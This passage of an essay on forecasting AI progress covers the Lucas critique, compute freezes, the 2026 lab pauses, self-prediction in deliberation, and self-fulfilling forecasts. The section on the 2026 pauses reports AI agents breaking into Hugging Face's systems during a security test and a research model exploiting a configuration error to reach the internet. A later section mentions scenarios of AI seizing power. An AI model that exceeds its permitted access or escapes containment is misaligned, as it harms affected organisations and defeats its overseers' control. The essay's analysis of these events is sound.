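Hanson (2008), in *Eliezer's Meta-level Determinism*, replied that Yudkowsky relied on an untested theory in which the rate of growth depends mainly on how deeply an innovation changes the process. He also thought the theory fitted history badly. For example, writing arrived at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and it seems implausible that writing caused farming. Yudkowsky denied holding so simple a theory.

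The "determinism" in Hanson's title is not about whether people choose freely, and his own forecast contained no decisions. He called it "unconditional" because he did not know which innovation would come next and offered one estimate to cover them all. But the two men disagreed about whether a forecaster can trust a measured trend without knowing what produces it, and that question matters for decisions too.

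Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, later connected this dispute to Lucas. He recalled asking the futurist Ray Kurzweil why a chart of Moore's Law, the steady doubling of what computer chips can do, continued at the same pace past the point where a $1,000 computer would be a billion times as powerful as a human brain. In his view, chips improve because engineers work on them, so faster engineers would produce faster improvement. If human researchers double computing speed every 18 months and then run on the computers they are improving, the next doubling takes 9 months, the one after that 4.5, and the infinite series adds up to 36 months. He did not believe the 36-month figure, but he did expect progress to become faster than the old trend.

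Evidence also supports Hanson's side. Psychologists have found that people predict better when they ask how long similar projects took than when they think through the details of the present one. This approach is called the "outside view". Hanson warned that anyone can invent hidden causes to explain a distant future, so forecasters should prefer ideas that have already worked on familiar cases. Yudkowsky conceded that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data, but answered that the experiments concerned tasks like Christmas shopping, which changes little from year to year. He added that people who take the outside view of AI each choose different past cases and get different answers.

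Yudkowsky used Lucas's point to argue that growth would speed up when AI replaced the researchers. The same reasoning implies that a spending freeze would slow growth down. Hanson's objection is weaker against the freeze because accountants record a company's budget, whereas Yudkowsky's underlying "difficulty" of making better chips is hard to observe.

In a footnote, Yudkowsky raised the possibility that Intel had adjusted its research spending to keep Moore's Law on schedule as the work got harder or easier. He did not know how to check this. If it did, the trend was smooth because of managers' spending decisions, and different decisions could have broken it.

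### The doubling time under a freeze

In the example of a milestone at 1,000 times today's effective compute, growth is tenfold a year, which means a doubling every 3.6 months. A forecaster who knew nothing about budgets could fit a line almost perfectly to ten years of such data. If companies then stop increasing their spending, effective compute grows only fourfold a year and doubles every 6 months, even though chips and algorithms are improving as fast as before. The forecaster's line is wrong from the day spending stops growing.

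A modeler can adjust the forecast for the freeze by splitting the trend into spending and technology, as the example does, and changing only spending. The milestone then comes after 4.3 years instead of 3. Lucas's argument applies to this calculation too, because people would respond to the freeze in ways that change the other numbers.

Companies might respond to a spending freeze before it starts. Suppose a government announces at the beginning of year one that spending must stop growing at the end of that year. Companies rush to build, and spending grows fivefold that year instead of 2.5-fold. Effective compute is then 20 times its starting level when the freeze begins, the remaining 50-fold increase takes 2.8 years, and companies reach the milestone after 3.8 years. The rush removes more than a third of the delay that an unexpected freeze would have caused.

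The example also leaves out the dependence of algorithmic progress on computing power, so a freeze would probably slow the technology down too.

### Capability trends that depend on investment

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) builds this dependence into a forecast of METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task that AI can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. From 2019 to 2025 the time horizon doubled about every 7 months, while the computing power that companies used for research and training also grew at a steady rate.

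Their model has two steps. The time horizon depends on effective compute, and so partly on algorithms. Algorithms improve through experiments, and in the long run their growth rate is a fixed multiple, r, of the growth rate of computing used for experiments. If companies divide their computing between training and experiments in constant proportions, then

growth of time horizon = c × (1 + r) × growth of computing power

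where c is the percentage by which the time horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1%. Whitfill and colleagues estimate c at about 0.45. If the growth of computing power halves, so does the growth of the time horizon.

Applying the second step to the 1,000-fold example makes the freeze much more costly. Suppose the 4-fold technical gain consists of 1.49-fold from cheaper chips, which is Epoch AI's figure, and 2.7-fold from algorithms. Before the freeze, computing power grows 2.5 × 1.49, or 3.7-fold a year. Afterwards it grows only 1.49-fold, which on a logarithmic scale is 30% of the earlier pace. Algorithmic progress falls to 30% of its earlier pace as well, or 1.35-fold a year. Effective compute then doubles about every 12 months, and the milestone arrives after 7.6 years:

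| Assumption about a freeze after year one | Effective compute doubles every | Milestone arrives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No freeze | 3.6 months | after 3 years |
| Freeze, algorithms improve as before | 6 months | after 4.3 years |
| Freeze, algorithms slow down with computing power | 12 months | after 7.6 years |

For their own forecast, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projections of its spending on computing, in which growth slows from about 2028. They forecast that AI will succeed at one-month tasks half the time in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the old trend implies. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress needed to reach them comes after the slowdown begins.

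The evidence for the rule is limited. When two quantities each grow at a steady rate, the ratio of their growth rates stays constant whether or not one causes the other, so the data from 2019 to 2025 cannot show that computing power drives the time horizon. That claim comes from the equations. Whitfill and colleagues tested one consequence of the equations on two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, each of which includes smaller and larger versions trained with the same algorithms. More computing power lengthened the time horizon at a similar rate in both families, and a single slope accounted for about 91% of the variation. But the gains seemed to level off for the largest models, and the researchers do not regard two families as decisive. When they allowed for the levelling off, the projected delay for one-week tasks rose from two years to seven.

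The model also assumes that computing power, not researchers, limits algorithmic progress. This rules out a burst of progress in which AI systems do the research themselves and improve software without much extra computing power. Counting human staff as a second input matters less, since halving the growth of computing power would still reduce the growth of the time horizon by about 45%, instead of 50%. The model's dates are also outdated, because Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead were using a doubling time of four months for coding tasks by early 2026. A faster trend is evidence against strict proportionality unless the growth of computing power sped up to match.

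Even this rule is a fitted relation of the kind that Lucas criticised. Companies followed it while computing was growing quickly, but a company that ran short might hire more researchers or run experiments that needed less computing. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon, similarly predicted that limits on computing would slow the trend somewhat, but that more investment in algorithms would make up part of the loss. If that is right, the delays in the table's last row and in the 2033 forecast are too long.

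### The pauses of 2026

Several leading companies briefly held back in the summer and autumn of 2026, providing the first such case to compare with these calculations. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gives the company's account of the restrictions that followed in August. Anthropic described its own measures in a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to reach the internet, and the company halted work on its most capable models. It resumed training on 1 October with internet access barred, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that a release had been shelved.

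| Decision | Dates in 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models it means to deploy | two weeks, announced 18 August |
| OpenAI holds back its largest planned run of this kind | until 28 August |
| Anthropic pauses its riskier training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise | several weeks, disclosed 31 August |
| OpenAI halts training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | announced by 25 September, training resumed 1 October |
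| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for public release in October | reported 28 September |

A natural place to look for an effect is Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many tests of AI systems into a single scale. Epoch AI estimated in September that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and it gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 167. On 23 October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the model was still tied for first with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. By 11 November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) noted in *The Epoch Brief* that this was higher than the trend before Astra would have predicted. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra soon equalled that score.

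The pauses were too small for the index to detect, so it cannot show that AI trends are unaffected by what companies decide. At a trend of 14 points a year, even a complete halt to all progress would leave the index only about half a point below trend after two weeks and one point below after four. Single releases move the record by more than that. For example, the step from 167 to 174 took about ten weeks, in which the trend would have added fewer than three points. Epoch AI also changed how it calculates the index (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*), so small differences between editions may not mean much.

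The pauses were also partial. The index follows the best model from any company, and the leading companies never all stopped at once. OpenAI kept releasing products during this period. It lists GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September and GPT-6.1 Sol, which came out during the halt, on 29 September. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, the work that resumed on 1 October was reinforcement learning and the internal use of advanced models. Nobody froze spending, and Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The input that matters most in Whitfill and colleagues' equation therefore kept growing throughout the pauses.

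Finally, the pauses are recent. Systems released in the autumn probably relied heavily on work done before August, and any effect on later systems may not show yet. Outsiders can usually test only the models a company lets them use, so the index also partly measures companies' decisions about which models to release and which to shelve.

None of this confirms Lucas's critique either. If the index had stalled in October, the cause could have been a hard technical problem or an accident of release dates. Companies may have adjusted to the pauses and made up the lost time, but the rise in November does not show that they did. Lucas's tax credit example is a reason not to use these events to predict the effect of a long moratorium. Companies that expect to resume within weeks keep their staff, go on building data centres and postpone a training run. If they expected a halt to last for years,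 they might cancel the data centres. A useful test would need a long and well-understood slowdown at several companies. If the index grew half as fast for a year, the shortfall would be about 7 points, which would be much easier to distinguish from the usual jumps.

Since October, discussion has moved towards deliberately controlling the pace of AI development. In early December, Mowshowitz's *AI #197* described a second essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on what pacing legislation should contain. OpenAI had published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested using it to help with pacing. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and a base model is a model before its later training. If a government limited progress by this measure, Lucas's argument would apply directly. Companies would have a reason to put more effort into later training, which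 improves what a model can do without improving its base model. Perplexity would then track capability less closely than before the limit.

### Parameters that might survive a change of policy

Lucas proposed that economists compare policies by estimating how people's behaviour depends on the policy rule, starting from parameters that the rule does not change. In his equation for the Phillips curve, expected inflation and σ² change with policy, but he expected β, which reflects people's tastes and production technology, to be fairly stable. *Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models* applies a similar idea to two existing models of the American economy, comparing different rates of money growth while letting people's expectations adjust to each.

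A modeller of AI can try the same with structural parameters, such as the planner's patience and risk aversion in *GATE*. A tax on computing would lower companies' expected return, and the model would calculate the new growth rate of spending. It would also produce the rush before an announced freeze, without the modeller having to add it by hand.

This reply is strong if the parameters stay the same, but preferences and norms can change. Lucas himself expected β to be only "reasonably stable over time". A board that has lived through a serious accident may become less willing to take risks, and engineers who have seen their company pause twice may come to see pausing as normal. A government rule can also change norms. If people start to disapprove of what the rule forbids, they may keep following it after the government repeals it.

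An economist can answer that only beliefs have changed in such cases, so executives who now favour a slower pace want the same things as before but think the risks are greater. An outsider would find it hard to tell whether beliefs or the companies' norms had changed, but the difference affects forecasts. A year of reassuring safety tests should bring back the old pace if only beliefs changed, but may not if norms did.

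A modeller can make attitudes to risk depend on, say, the number of recent accidents, but then that relation has to stay the same. A parameter only has to stay stable over the forecast period and under the policy in question, so this regress is less serious than it may seem. Attitudes to risk probably change little in three ordinary years, which makes them a better basis for a forecast than last year's spending growth. But they might change within a week of a disaster, which is one of the likelier reasons for a government to order a freeze.

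Lucas's remedy also leaves out the government's own choices, because it lets an economist vary the government's rule at will while everybody else responds to it. Grossman, in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, cites work showing that this approach is open to Lucas's own objection, and proposes modelling policy as a choice too. He separates counterfactuals from forecasts. A counterfactual describes what would follow if a government adopted a certain rule, and a model of AI development can calculate one by setting spending growth to 1. A forecast must also include the probability that the government will adopt the rule, which depends partly on what AI systems have done by then and how officials react.

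## Whether people can predict choices they have yet to make

A forecast of AI development needs a probability that somebody will decide to slow down, and the obvious person to ask is whoever will make that decision. Suppose an analyst asks the head of an AI laboratory how likely the laboratory is to pause next year. If she answers "20%", she is predicting her own decision as she would an outside event. Some philosophers think she cannot sensibly assign a probability to her decision while she is still making it, although the analyst can. If they are right, half of claim (c) is true, because an observer can assign a probability to a choice when the person choosing cannot.

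### Deliberation and prediction

The philosopher Isaac Levi summarized this view as "deliberation crowds out prediction". *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (Rabinowicz 2002) distinguishes two versions. In the weak version, people choosing among several options cannot be certain which one they will take, while in the strong version they cannot assign those options any probabilities. Levi and Wolfgang Spohn defend the strong version, which rules out the head's 20%.

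Whether someone's answer about their own choice is a prediction depends on the exact question. Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, imagine the owner of a guesthouse asking a guest whether he will have toast today and whether he expects to order toast tomorrow. If the guest says yes to toast today, he has placed an order, and the owner can charge him for it even if he doesn't eat it. His answer about tomorrow is only a forecast, and he can order something else in the morning.

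If the head is deciding now whether the laboratory will pause next year, her answer is like an order. If she will not decide until June, Levi allows her to predict her choice as she would anyone else's. This exception is narrower than it looks because, as Rabinowicz notes, the strong version also covers later events whose probability depends on a present choice. If she could commit the laboratory today, perhaps by giving an outside inspector the power to halt training, what happens in June depends partly on what she does now.

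### The betting argument

The main argument for the strong version starts from a common way of measuring belief. An analyst who thinks a pause is 20% likely would pay up to 20 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the laboratory pauses, and would sell the same bet for anything above 20 cents. But the laboratory's head can make either side of the bet win, so the price she would pay doesn't measure how likely she thinks a pause is.

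Spohn's point was that her response depends on how much she stands to gain, whatever the odds. Suppose carrying on is worth $4 million more to her than pausing. With figures that Rabinowicz uses to reconstruct the argument, she might be offered either of two bets on a pause:

| Price of the bet | Payment if the laboratory pauses | Price ÷ payment | Net gain from pausing | What she does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
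| $10 million | $15 million | 2/3 | $5 million | buys the bet and pauses |
| $4 million | $6 million | 2/3 | $2 million | declines and carries on |

An observer would want both bets if they thought a pause more than two-thirds likely, and neither if they thought it less likely. The head takes one and refuses the other at the same odds, so no single probability explains her behaviour.

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, draws a stronger conclusion:

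1. A person's probability for an event is the fair price of a bet that pays $1 if it happens.
2. The head prefers carrying on. She would pay any price up to $1 for a bet on carrying on, because she can then carry on and collect. Her probability of carrying on is therefore 100%.
3. An option that she is certain not to take is not open to her, so pausing is not open to her.
4. The only options left are those that a rational person would choose anyway, so the principles of rational choice have nothing to rule out.

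Levi calls this result "death to any non trivial account of rational choice". He avoids it by dropping the assumption that the head assigns a probability to her own decision while she is deciding.

Spohn also had a simpler argument that doesn't rely on bets. To choose between pausing and carrying on, the head needs to know what would follow from each and how much she would like it. She doesn't need a probability that she will pause to make this comparison, so there is no reason to assume she has one.

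### What the critics reject

Rabinowicz accepts that the head has no fair betting price for her own decision, but denies that this leaves her without a probability. If offering a bet changes how likely an event is, the bet is a bad measure of what she believed beforehand. Hájek (2016) rejects the same premise in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*. For example, he is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but he would be much less confident if somebody had promised him a million dollars for doing so, because he would lie awake worrying.

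Rabinowicz describes a bet that could measure the head's probability without affecting it. The head agrees to take one side of a bet on a pause at a fixed price, with no idea which side the other party will give her. As the buyer she would profit from pausing, and as the seller from carrying on, so the agreement gives her no new reason to do either. If she thinks a pause is 20% likely and judges the agreement by its worse side, she will accept only a price of 20 cents on the dollar. At 25 cents, for example, she would expect to lose 5 cents as the buyer. Rabinowicz admits that people are hardly ever this uncertain about which side they will get, so the method has little practical use.

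Levi replied that he had always meant his argument to depend on equating probabilities with betting prices. He accepts that, without this assumption, the head may have a probability for pausing, but he thinks it is of no use to her in deciding whether to pause.

Hájek also disputes two later steps. The head may be unsure whether she will choose rationally when the time comes, and even if she were certain of that, she might not yet have worked out which option is rational. She could also be certain that she will not pause and still be able to pause. He adds that she usually has better evidence than the analyst about what she will choose, since she knows how people in her position have behaved and can also notice which way she is leaning.

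James Joyce, another critic of Levi, builds on this point in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* (2007), arguing that people who are deliberating can create evidence about their own acts that outweighs earlier correlations. Suppose one laboratory in five has paused in similar circumstances. Once the head forms a firm intention to pause, that intention is much better evidence of what she will do next year than the record of the other laboratories. Joyce therefore holds that someone can be free to choose and still have beliefs about what she will choose.

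Rabinowicz answers Spohn's simpler argument by showing how the head can use a probability for her own choice. If she thinks a pause very unlikely and it looks unattractive anyway, she can save time by not planning one. Her probability also matters if a rival is good at guessing what she will do, and plans to race when it expects her to pause and hold back when it expects her to carry on. As she leans towards pausing, she has more reason to expect the rival to race, which makes pausing less attractive. She then leans the other way, and pausing looks safer again. Her changing estimate of her own choice partly explains her indecision.

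These replies seriously weaken the betting argument. If bets can't measure a person's probability for a choice they control, that doesn't show the person has no such probability. But most of the uses Rabinowicz finds for these probabilities concern how to deliberate or what other people expect, and neither makes a high probability of pausing a reason to pause. Joyce agrees with Levi on this, and calls reasoning of the form "I am likely to do this, so I should" fallacious.

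### Liu and Price's defence

Liu and Price defend a version of the thesis that does not rely on bets. They start from an observation they take from the philosopher Richard Moran. If someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you check the weather rather than look for evidence about your state of mind. Similarly, if someone asks the head whether she will pause while she is still deciding, she answers by considering whether pausing is a good idea. She learns what she will do by weighing reasons and deciding. *Heart of DARCness* concludes that she cannot deliberate in this way and estimate her choice from evidence at the same time.

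*Prediction and Decision* (2026) makes a related distinction between predicting an action and deciding on it. Both give people a view of their future, but in a decision that view rests on their reasons for acting. In the paper's example, scientists can control a volunteer's actions through a brain chip, and they announce that they will send the volunteer for a walk at lunchtime. The volunteer believes them and predicts the walk, but has not decided to take it.

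Hájek objects that the strong version would make the head's probabilities vanish when she starts deliberating and reappear when she stops, without her receiving any new evidence. The gaps would also spread. If the laboratory will cancel a chip order only if it pauses, she could have no probability for the cancellation either. Liu and Price reply that such gaps are ordinary. A detective who has just found an important clue is no longer 75% sure that the butler did it, but she has no new figure yet because she is still working out what the clue means. Everything that depends on the butler's guilt is equally unsettled.

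Liu and Price also concede that much depends on what words mean. A program on the head's phone could keep predicting her decision while she deliberates, and somebody could call its output her probability. They would not call it that, because the program shares no responsibility for the decision. In a companion paper, *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (2019), they argue that Joyce's dispute with Levi is also mostly about words. Joyce, unlike Levi, counts a half-formed intention to pause as a belief about pausing.

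The surviving version of the thesis is only that the analyst's 20% figure cannot substitute for making the decision. The head still has no reason to doubt the figure, and she can remember it.

### One decision in two models

The analyst can therefore enter a 20% chance of a pause in a model without error. If the head uses the same model to decide what to do, she should remove the 20% and run the model once with a pause and once without, which produces conditional forecasts of what would follow from each decision. She should still enter a probability for anything that other people will decide, including whether a rival pauses. The rival's head would instead enter a probability for the first head's decision and run the model with and without a pause by the rival, so the two heads need different versions of the model even if they agree about every fact.

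In principle, the analyst's estimate could be very accurate. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers a harder case, in which someone sees a prediction of their own action and defies it. This problem arises when a forecast influences the choice it predicts, so an analyst can avoid it by keeping the forecast private.

### Excuses and evidence of weakness

The head's own record is awkward evidence about what she will choose. Suppose she has kept only 30% of her past promises to pause for safety tests, because rivals kept releasing new systems. *Deliberation and prediction* (Vavova, 2016) discusses a similar case, in which someone wants to run a marathon but has kept about 30% of past exercise resolutions. It compares this with a marathon that admits runners by lottery, with a 30% chance of a place. A bookmaker can treat the two cases alike, but the runner can't, because sticking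 to a training plan is up to the runner and winning a lottery isn't.

If the head says that laboratories like hers never hold out against competition, she makes the mistake that Vavova describes, treating something under her control as if it were not. Even if her statistics are accurate, she could be using them as an excuse, and she may bring about the failure she predicts.

Ignoring the 30% would be a mistake as well. Vavova's example is a longtime smoker who ignores how hard it is to quit, and so tries to do it suddenly and without support. The head can use her record in the same way, as information about how difficult it will be to keep her promise. Say that announcing a pause and keeping to it is worth 10, announcing one and abandoning it is worth −5 because nobody will trust the laboratory again, and announcing nothing is worth 0:

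| Plan | Chance of keeping to the pause | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Announce nothing | no pause announced | 0 |
| Announce a pause | 30% | 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 5 = −0.5 |
| Announce a pause and pay 1 to let an inspector enforce it | 80% | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 − 1 = 6 |

She will announce a pause and probably abandon it if she ignores her record, and she will announce nothing if she treats the 30% as fixed. Her best plan is to treat the 30% as a reason to change the conditions that produced it. She can find that plan only by asking why she gave way before, because a single number for her reliability doesn't include the reasons.

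Sometimes no inspector is available, and announcing nothing is the best option the head can expect to have. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) finds no good case for completely banning people from using predictions of their own choices when they deliberate. But it argues that the standards that would guide a fully rational and strong-willed person still have some force for people who fall short of them. On this view, the head may be right to announce nothing, but colleagues can still criticise her for being someone who would have abandoned the pause.

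### Companies and states

In practice, a pause may need the agreement of a board, whose members can forecast one another's votes. Suppose the head has one of seven equal votes, a pause needs four, and she thinks each of the other six members has an independent 40% chance of voting for it. The chance of a pause is about 18% if she votes against it and about 46% if she votes for it, because there is a 28% chance that the others split three to three. An analyst who thinks she is equally likely to vote either way would put the chance of a pause at 32%.

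The head therefore observes six votes and decides one. Even under the strong version of the thesis, she can arrive at the 18% and the 46%, because each is conditional on how she votes. The thesis rules out only the 32%, which she doesn't need in order to vote.

It is less clear whether the thesis applies to the board as a whole. Hájek finds it especially implausible for groups, and he has a point if the obstacle is limited attention. One person may be unable to weigh a decision and calculate its probability at the same time, but a company's board can weigh the decision while its analysts calculate the probability. If the obstacle is responsibility, as Liu and Price think, the analysts are in the same position as the program on the head's phone. They can forecast the vote, but the board still has to hold it. If the board reads "32%" in their report and drops the pause from its agenda, it has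 made a decision, even though it appears only to have accepted a forecast.

A state can either decide a future choice or only predict it, depending on who will hold office. A government that can order a pause in AI development next year is a decider, even if its own civil servants can predict what it will do. If an election comes first, the present government can only estimate what its successor will choose, although it can pass a law that makes a pause easier or harder to order.

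One engineer among thousands can predict whether the company will go ahead with its next training run almost as an outside observer would, because one resignation would hardly change the decision. Together, the engineers might be able to stop the run by refusing to work on it. But if each relies on a forecast that the others will keep working, they may all keep working, even if most would have preferred to refuse.

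## Forecasts that influence the choices they describe

Forecasters publish most of their work on AI development, and executives, investors and officials read it and may act on it. Such a forecast is reflexive, meaning that publishing it changes the chance of what it predicts. In the other half of claim (c), critics say that publishing a number for what people will choose can do harm, because readers who think a race is coming anyway stop trying to prevent it or hurry to join it.

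### Huang and Dai on *AI 2027*

Saffron Huang, who studies AI's effects on society at the AI company Anthropic, criticized the scenario *AI 2027* shortly after it came out in 2025. She called trying to predict AI outcomes accurately "highly counterproductive for good outcomes". Kokotajlo and his colleagues had stressed their credentials as forecasters and embedded their research in a very specific story. Huang thought people new to the subject would see the events in it as more or less inevitable.

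Huang explained the objection in a conversation with Jessica Dai of the online magazine Reboot. She doesn't want people to feel that the future happens to them, least of all the people who write and read such forecasts, since they have more influence over AI than most. She wanted the forecasters to list the main causes of AI progress and explain what anyone could do to change its direction. A friend of hers who works in AI safety found the scenario depressing, and Huang asked what use that was. Dai said that the scenario unfolded like a film, and that she couldn't tell what its writers would change about the world if they could.

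Huang also thinks the forecasters misjudge how people behave. In the story, AI safety researchers let copies of an AI take over their own research with too few checks, although they are the people most afraid of what it might do. Employers replace their staff with AI as if nobody had to decide to do it. When things go well, this is largely due to luck, technical effort and "virtuous people winning power struggles", with little coordination between institutions. She contrasts this with climate policy, where everybody has to cut emissions, so coordination is central. Dai adds that most people are odd in some way and that their oddities affect which products and policies they pursue, but the story leaves this out.

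A modeller could answer the complaints about behaviour by changing the assumptions, such as making employers slower or treaties more likely. The complaint about agency is harder to answer because it would apply even if every event in the scenario were correct.

Dai suggested how a forecast might cause what it predicts. If officials start out believing that a rival wants to escalate, they read each of its moves as escalation and respond in ways that make the rival escalate. The stag hunt, in which each side does best if both pause, makes this mechanism precise. If each side will pause only when it is more than 50% sure that the other will, and each is 60% sure, both pause. If a widely read forecast of a race then lowers each side's confidence to 45%, both race, although only their expectations of each other have changed.

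Huang gave venture capital as another example. Investors fund a technology because people are excited about it, and the funding then helps that technology win the market.

Dai thought that only some forecasts influence the choices they describe. People who bet on the next pope, for example, have no influence on the cardinals. But some people blame Hillary Clinton's defeat in 2016 partly on forecasts that gave her such good odds that her supporters stayed at home. Dai admitted that this is hard to confirm, since nobody volunteers that as their reason for not voting. She proposed judging a forecast partly by how readers are likely to respond to it. If a typical reader of *AI 2027* gets scared and writes to a member of Congress, that serves the forecasters' purpose, whereas a confident supporter who stays at home hurts the candidate.

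### Kokotajlo's reply

Kokotajlo and his co-authors had anticipated part of this. They note in a footnote to *AI 2027* that people sometimes mix prediction with recommendation in the hope of creating a self-fulfilling prophecy, but write that they "emphatically are not doing this" and hope the events won't happen. The footnote addresses their intentions, while Huang's objection concerns the effect on readers, which could be the same whatever they intended.

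Kokotajlo also replied to Huang's post. By her account, he said that his group did not want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and did not expect to influence the companies much. He said policy recommendations would follow and would make more sense once people understood where AI was heading by default. He also preferred a broad public conversation to a few powerful people using their influence behind the scenes, because he thought there were "no adults in the room". Huang found this reasonable but thought he underrated his own influence. She asked why the group had not waited to publish the scenario until the recommendations were ready.

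He went further in an interview with the journalist Jasmine Sun, published on jasmi.news as *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*. He worried that AI companies would use *AI 2027* in their pitches to investors, raise more money and go faster. They might also cite it to justify cutting corners on safety, arguing that China or a less careful company would otherwise get there first. The thought kept him awake at night "a bit", but he believed the companies would have found another justification for what they already wanted to do, so the scenario made little difference to them. He also thought the public needed to know about the danger. He said that if a bus is heading for a cliff, it would be silly to keep quiet for fear that the driver might accelerate, when the best hope is that the driver will brake.

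His defence requires the public to be easier to influence than the companies. That's possible, since the companies have already made up their minds and most voters haven't. But in *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*, his own group, the AI Futures Project, stood by its prediction that only 4% of Americans would name AI as the country's most important problem in a 2027 Gallup poll, partly because companies would keep the most frightening systems secret. (Climate change had scored 1% the month before.) If so few people make AI their main concern, it is unclear who would get the companies to slow down.

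Sun also asked about the forecast's possible effect on AI models. AI companies train their models on text from the internet, so a model might learn from *AI 2027* that AI systems are expected to seize power. Kokotajlo took this concern less seriously. He compared it to finding raccoons in the machinery of a moon rocket. The engineers should remove the raccoons, but nobody should board the rocket even then. Likewise, an AI system that one story could turn against its makers would be unsafe even if it never read the story.

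### Véliz on who benefits from predictions

The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz directs a similar criticism mainly at technology executives. Véliz (2026), in *The Future Doesn’t Get Predicted — It Gets Produced*, was responding to a wave of alarming statements about AI that September, and she gave as an example the prediction that AI has more than a 10% chance of destroying humanity by 2030. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

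1. A prediction is never a fact, because facts belong to the present and the past.
2. An executive who predicts that his product will be the most important in history is selling it. People who believe him buy it, which helps to make the prediction true.
3. Most predictions therefore contain a hidden order, and to believe them uncritically is to obey in advance.
4. A prediction can fulfil itself only if people believe it and act accordingly, so they can defeat it by refusing.

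Her example of a refusal is camera-equipped glasses. They have failed in the market before, and she thinks consumers can make them fail again. She advises people to ask who is making a prediction, what evidence it rests on and who gains if others believe it. In an earlier essay, Véliz (2026) connected prediction with control more directly, arguing that if we know what someone will do tomorrow, there is a good chance we are determining it.

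Véliz's argument works best for sales forecasts, where people who believe the forecast buy the product and so help make it true. It is weaker for warnings. Someone who believes that AI may destroy humanity might demand that companies stop, which would make the prediction less likely to come true. Véliz answers that an executive may frighten people into giving him more power to control the thing he is building. That can happen, but fear can also lead to tighter limits on companies, and the forecaster's motive doesn't show which will result. A self-interested forecast may also be correct. The relevant questions here are the ones Véliz asks about evidence, which apply equally to forecasters with nothing to sell.

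Whether people can defeat a prediction by refusing to believe it also depends on which people refuse. If consumers reject smart glasses, the product fails. But a few large investors can pay for the next training run whether or not the public believes the forecast, and a public that dismisses it may be less likely to stop them.

### A forecast that allows for its own effect

Despite the critics' point, a public forecast can be accurate under fairly general conditions, as two papers showed in 1954. The difficulty is that readers react to the announced number and make it wrong, and if the forecaster corrects it, they react to the correction. Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* and their colleague Simon's *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions* both used a fixed-point theorem that Simon had suggested. Simon's case was an opinion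 poll that leads some voters to join the leading candidate and others to rally to the one behind.

Let x be the announced chance that the leading AI laboratories will keep racing, and suppose that the announcement alarms people enough to make the real chance

f(x) = 0.9 − 0.6x

If a forecaster says nothing alarming (x = 0), the chance of racing is 90%. Announcing 90% would be inaccurate, because the alarm would lower the chance to 36%. For the announced chance x to be accurate, it must satisfy x = 0.9 − 0.6x, which gives x = 0.9 / 1.6, or 56.25%.

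| Announced chance of racing | Resulting chance | Error, in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 36% | 54 too high |
| 70% | 48% | 22 too high |
| 56.25% | 56.25% | none |
| 30% | 72% | 42 too low |

The general proof for a single probability starts from the fact that an announcement of 0% can't be too high and an announcement of 100% can't be too low. If the reaction is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the announcement never causes a sudden change in the result, then at least one announcement from 0% to 100% must match the result it produces. The theorem that the 1954 papers relied on extends this to forecasts of several quantities at once.

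This refutes the claim that public reaction always makes accurate prediction impossible. It is less useful to a working forecaster, who has to know f. Nobody has measured how much a forecast of an AI race changes the chance of one, and f may combine large reactions in opposite directions. For example, the −0.6x could be the sum of +0.3x from investors who hurry to join the race and −0.9x from governments that try to stop it. A forecaster who noticed only the investors would wrongly conclude that forecasting a higher chance of a race makes one more likely.

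The formula also assumes that everybody hears and believes x. In practice, the reaction depends on who announces x and what the audience thinks of earlier announcements.

Huang's remark about accuracy can also be taken literally in this example. If racing is dangerous, announcing the accurate 56% leaves the world worse off than announcing a false 90%, which lowers the danger to 36%. A forecaster who cares about the outcome therefore has a motive to exaggerate. But readers who discover the exaggeration will discount the next warning, which changes f, much as Lucas's sellers stopped responding to inflation once they expected it. Huang was not asking forecasters to lie, and the AI Futures Project says its top priority is being correct, ahead of reaching a wide audience or persuading powerful groups.

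### No accurate announcement, or several

If the reaction has a jump, there may be no accurate announcement. Suppose a government promises to impose strict controls as soon as the official forecast of racing rises above 50%. The chance of racing is then

- 80% if x is at most 50%;
- 20% if x is above 50%.

If the forecaster announces 50%, the actual figure turns out to be 80%, and if the forecaster announces 51%, it turns out to be 20%. Whatever the forecaster announces, the forecast is off by at least 30 percentage points.

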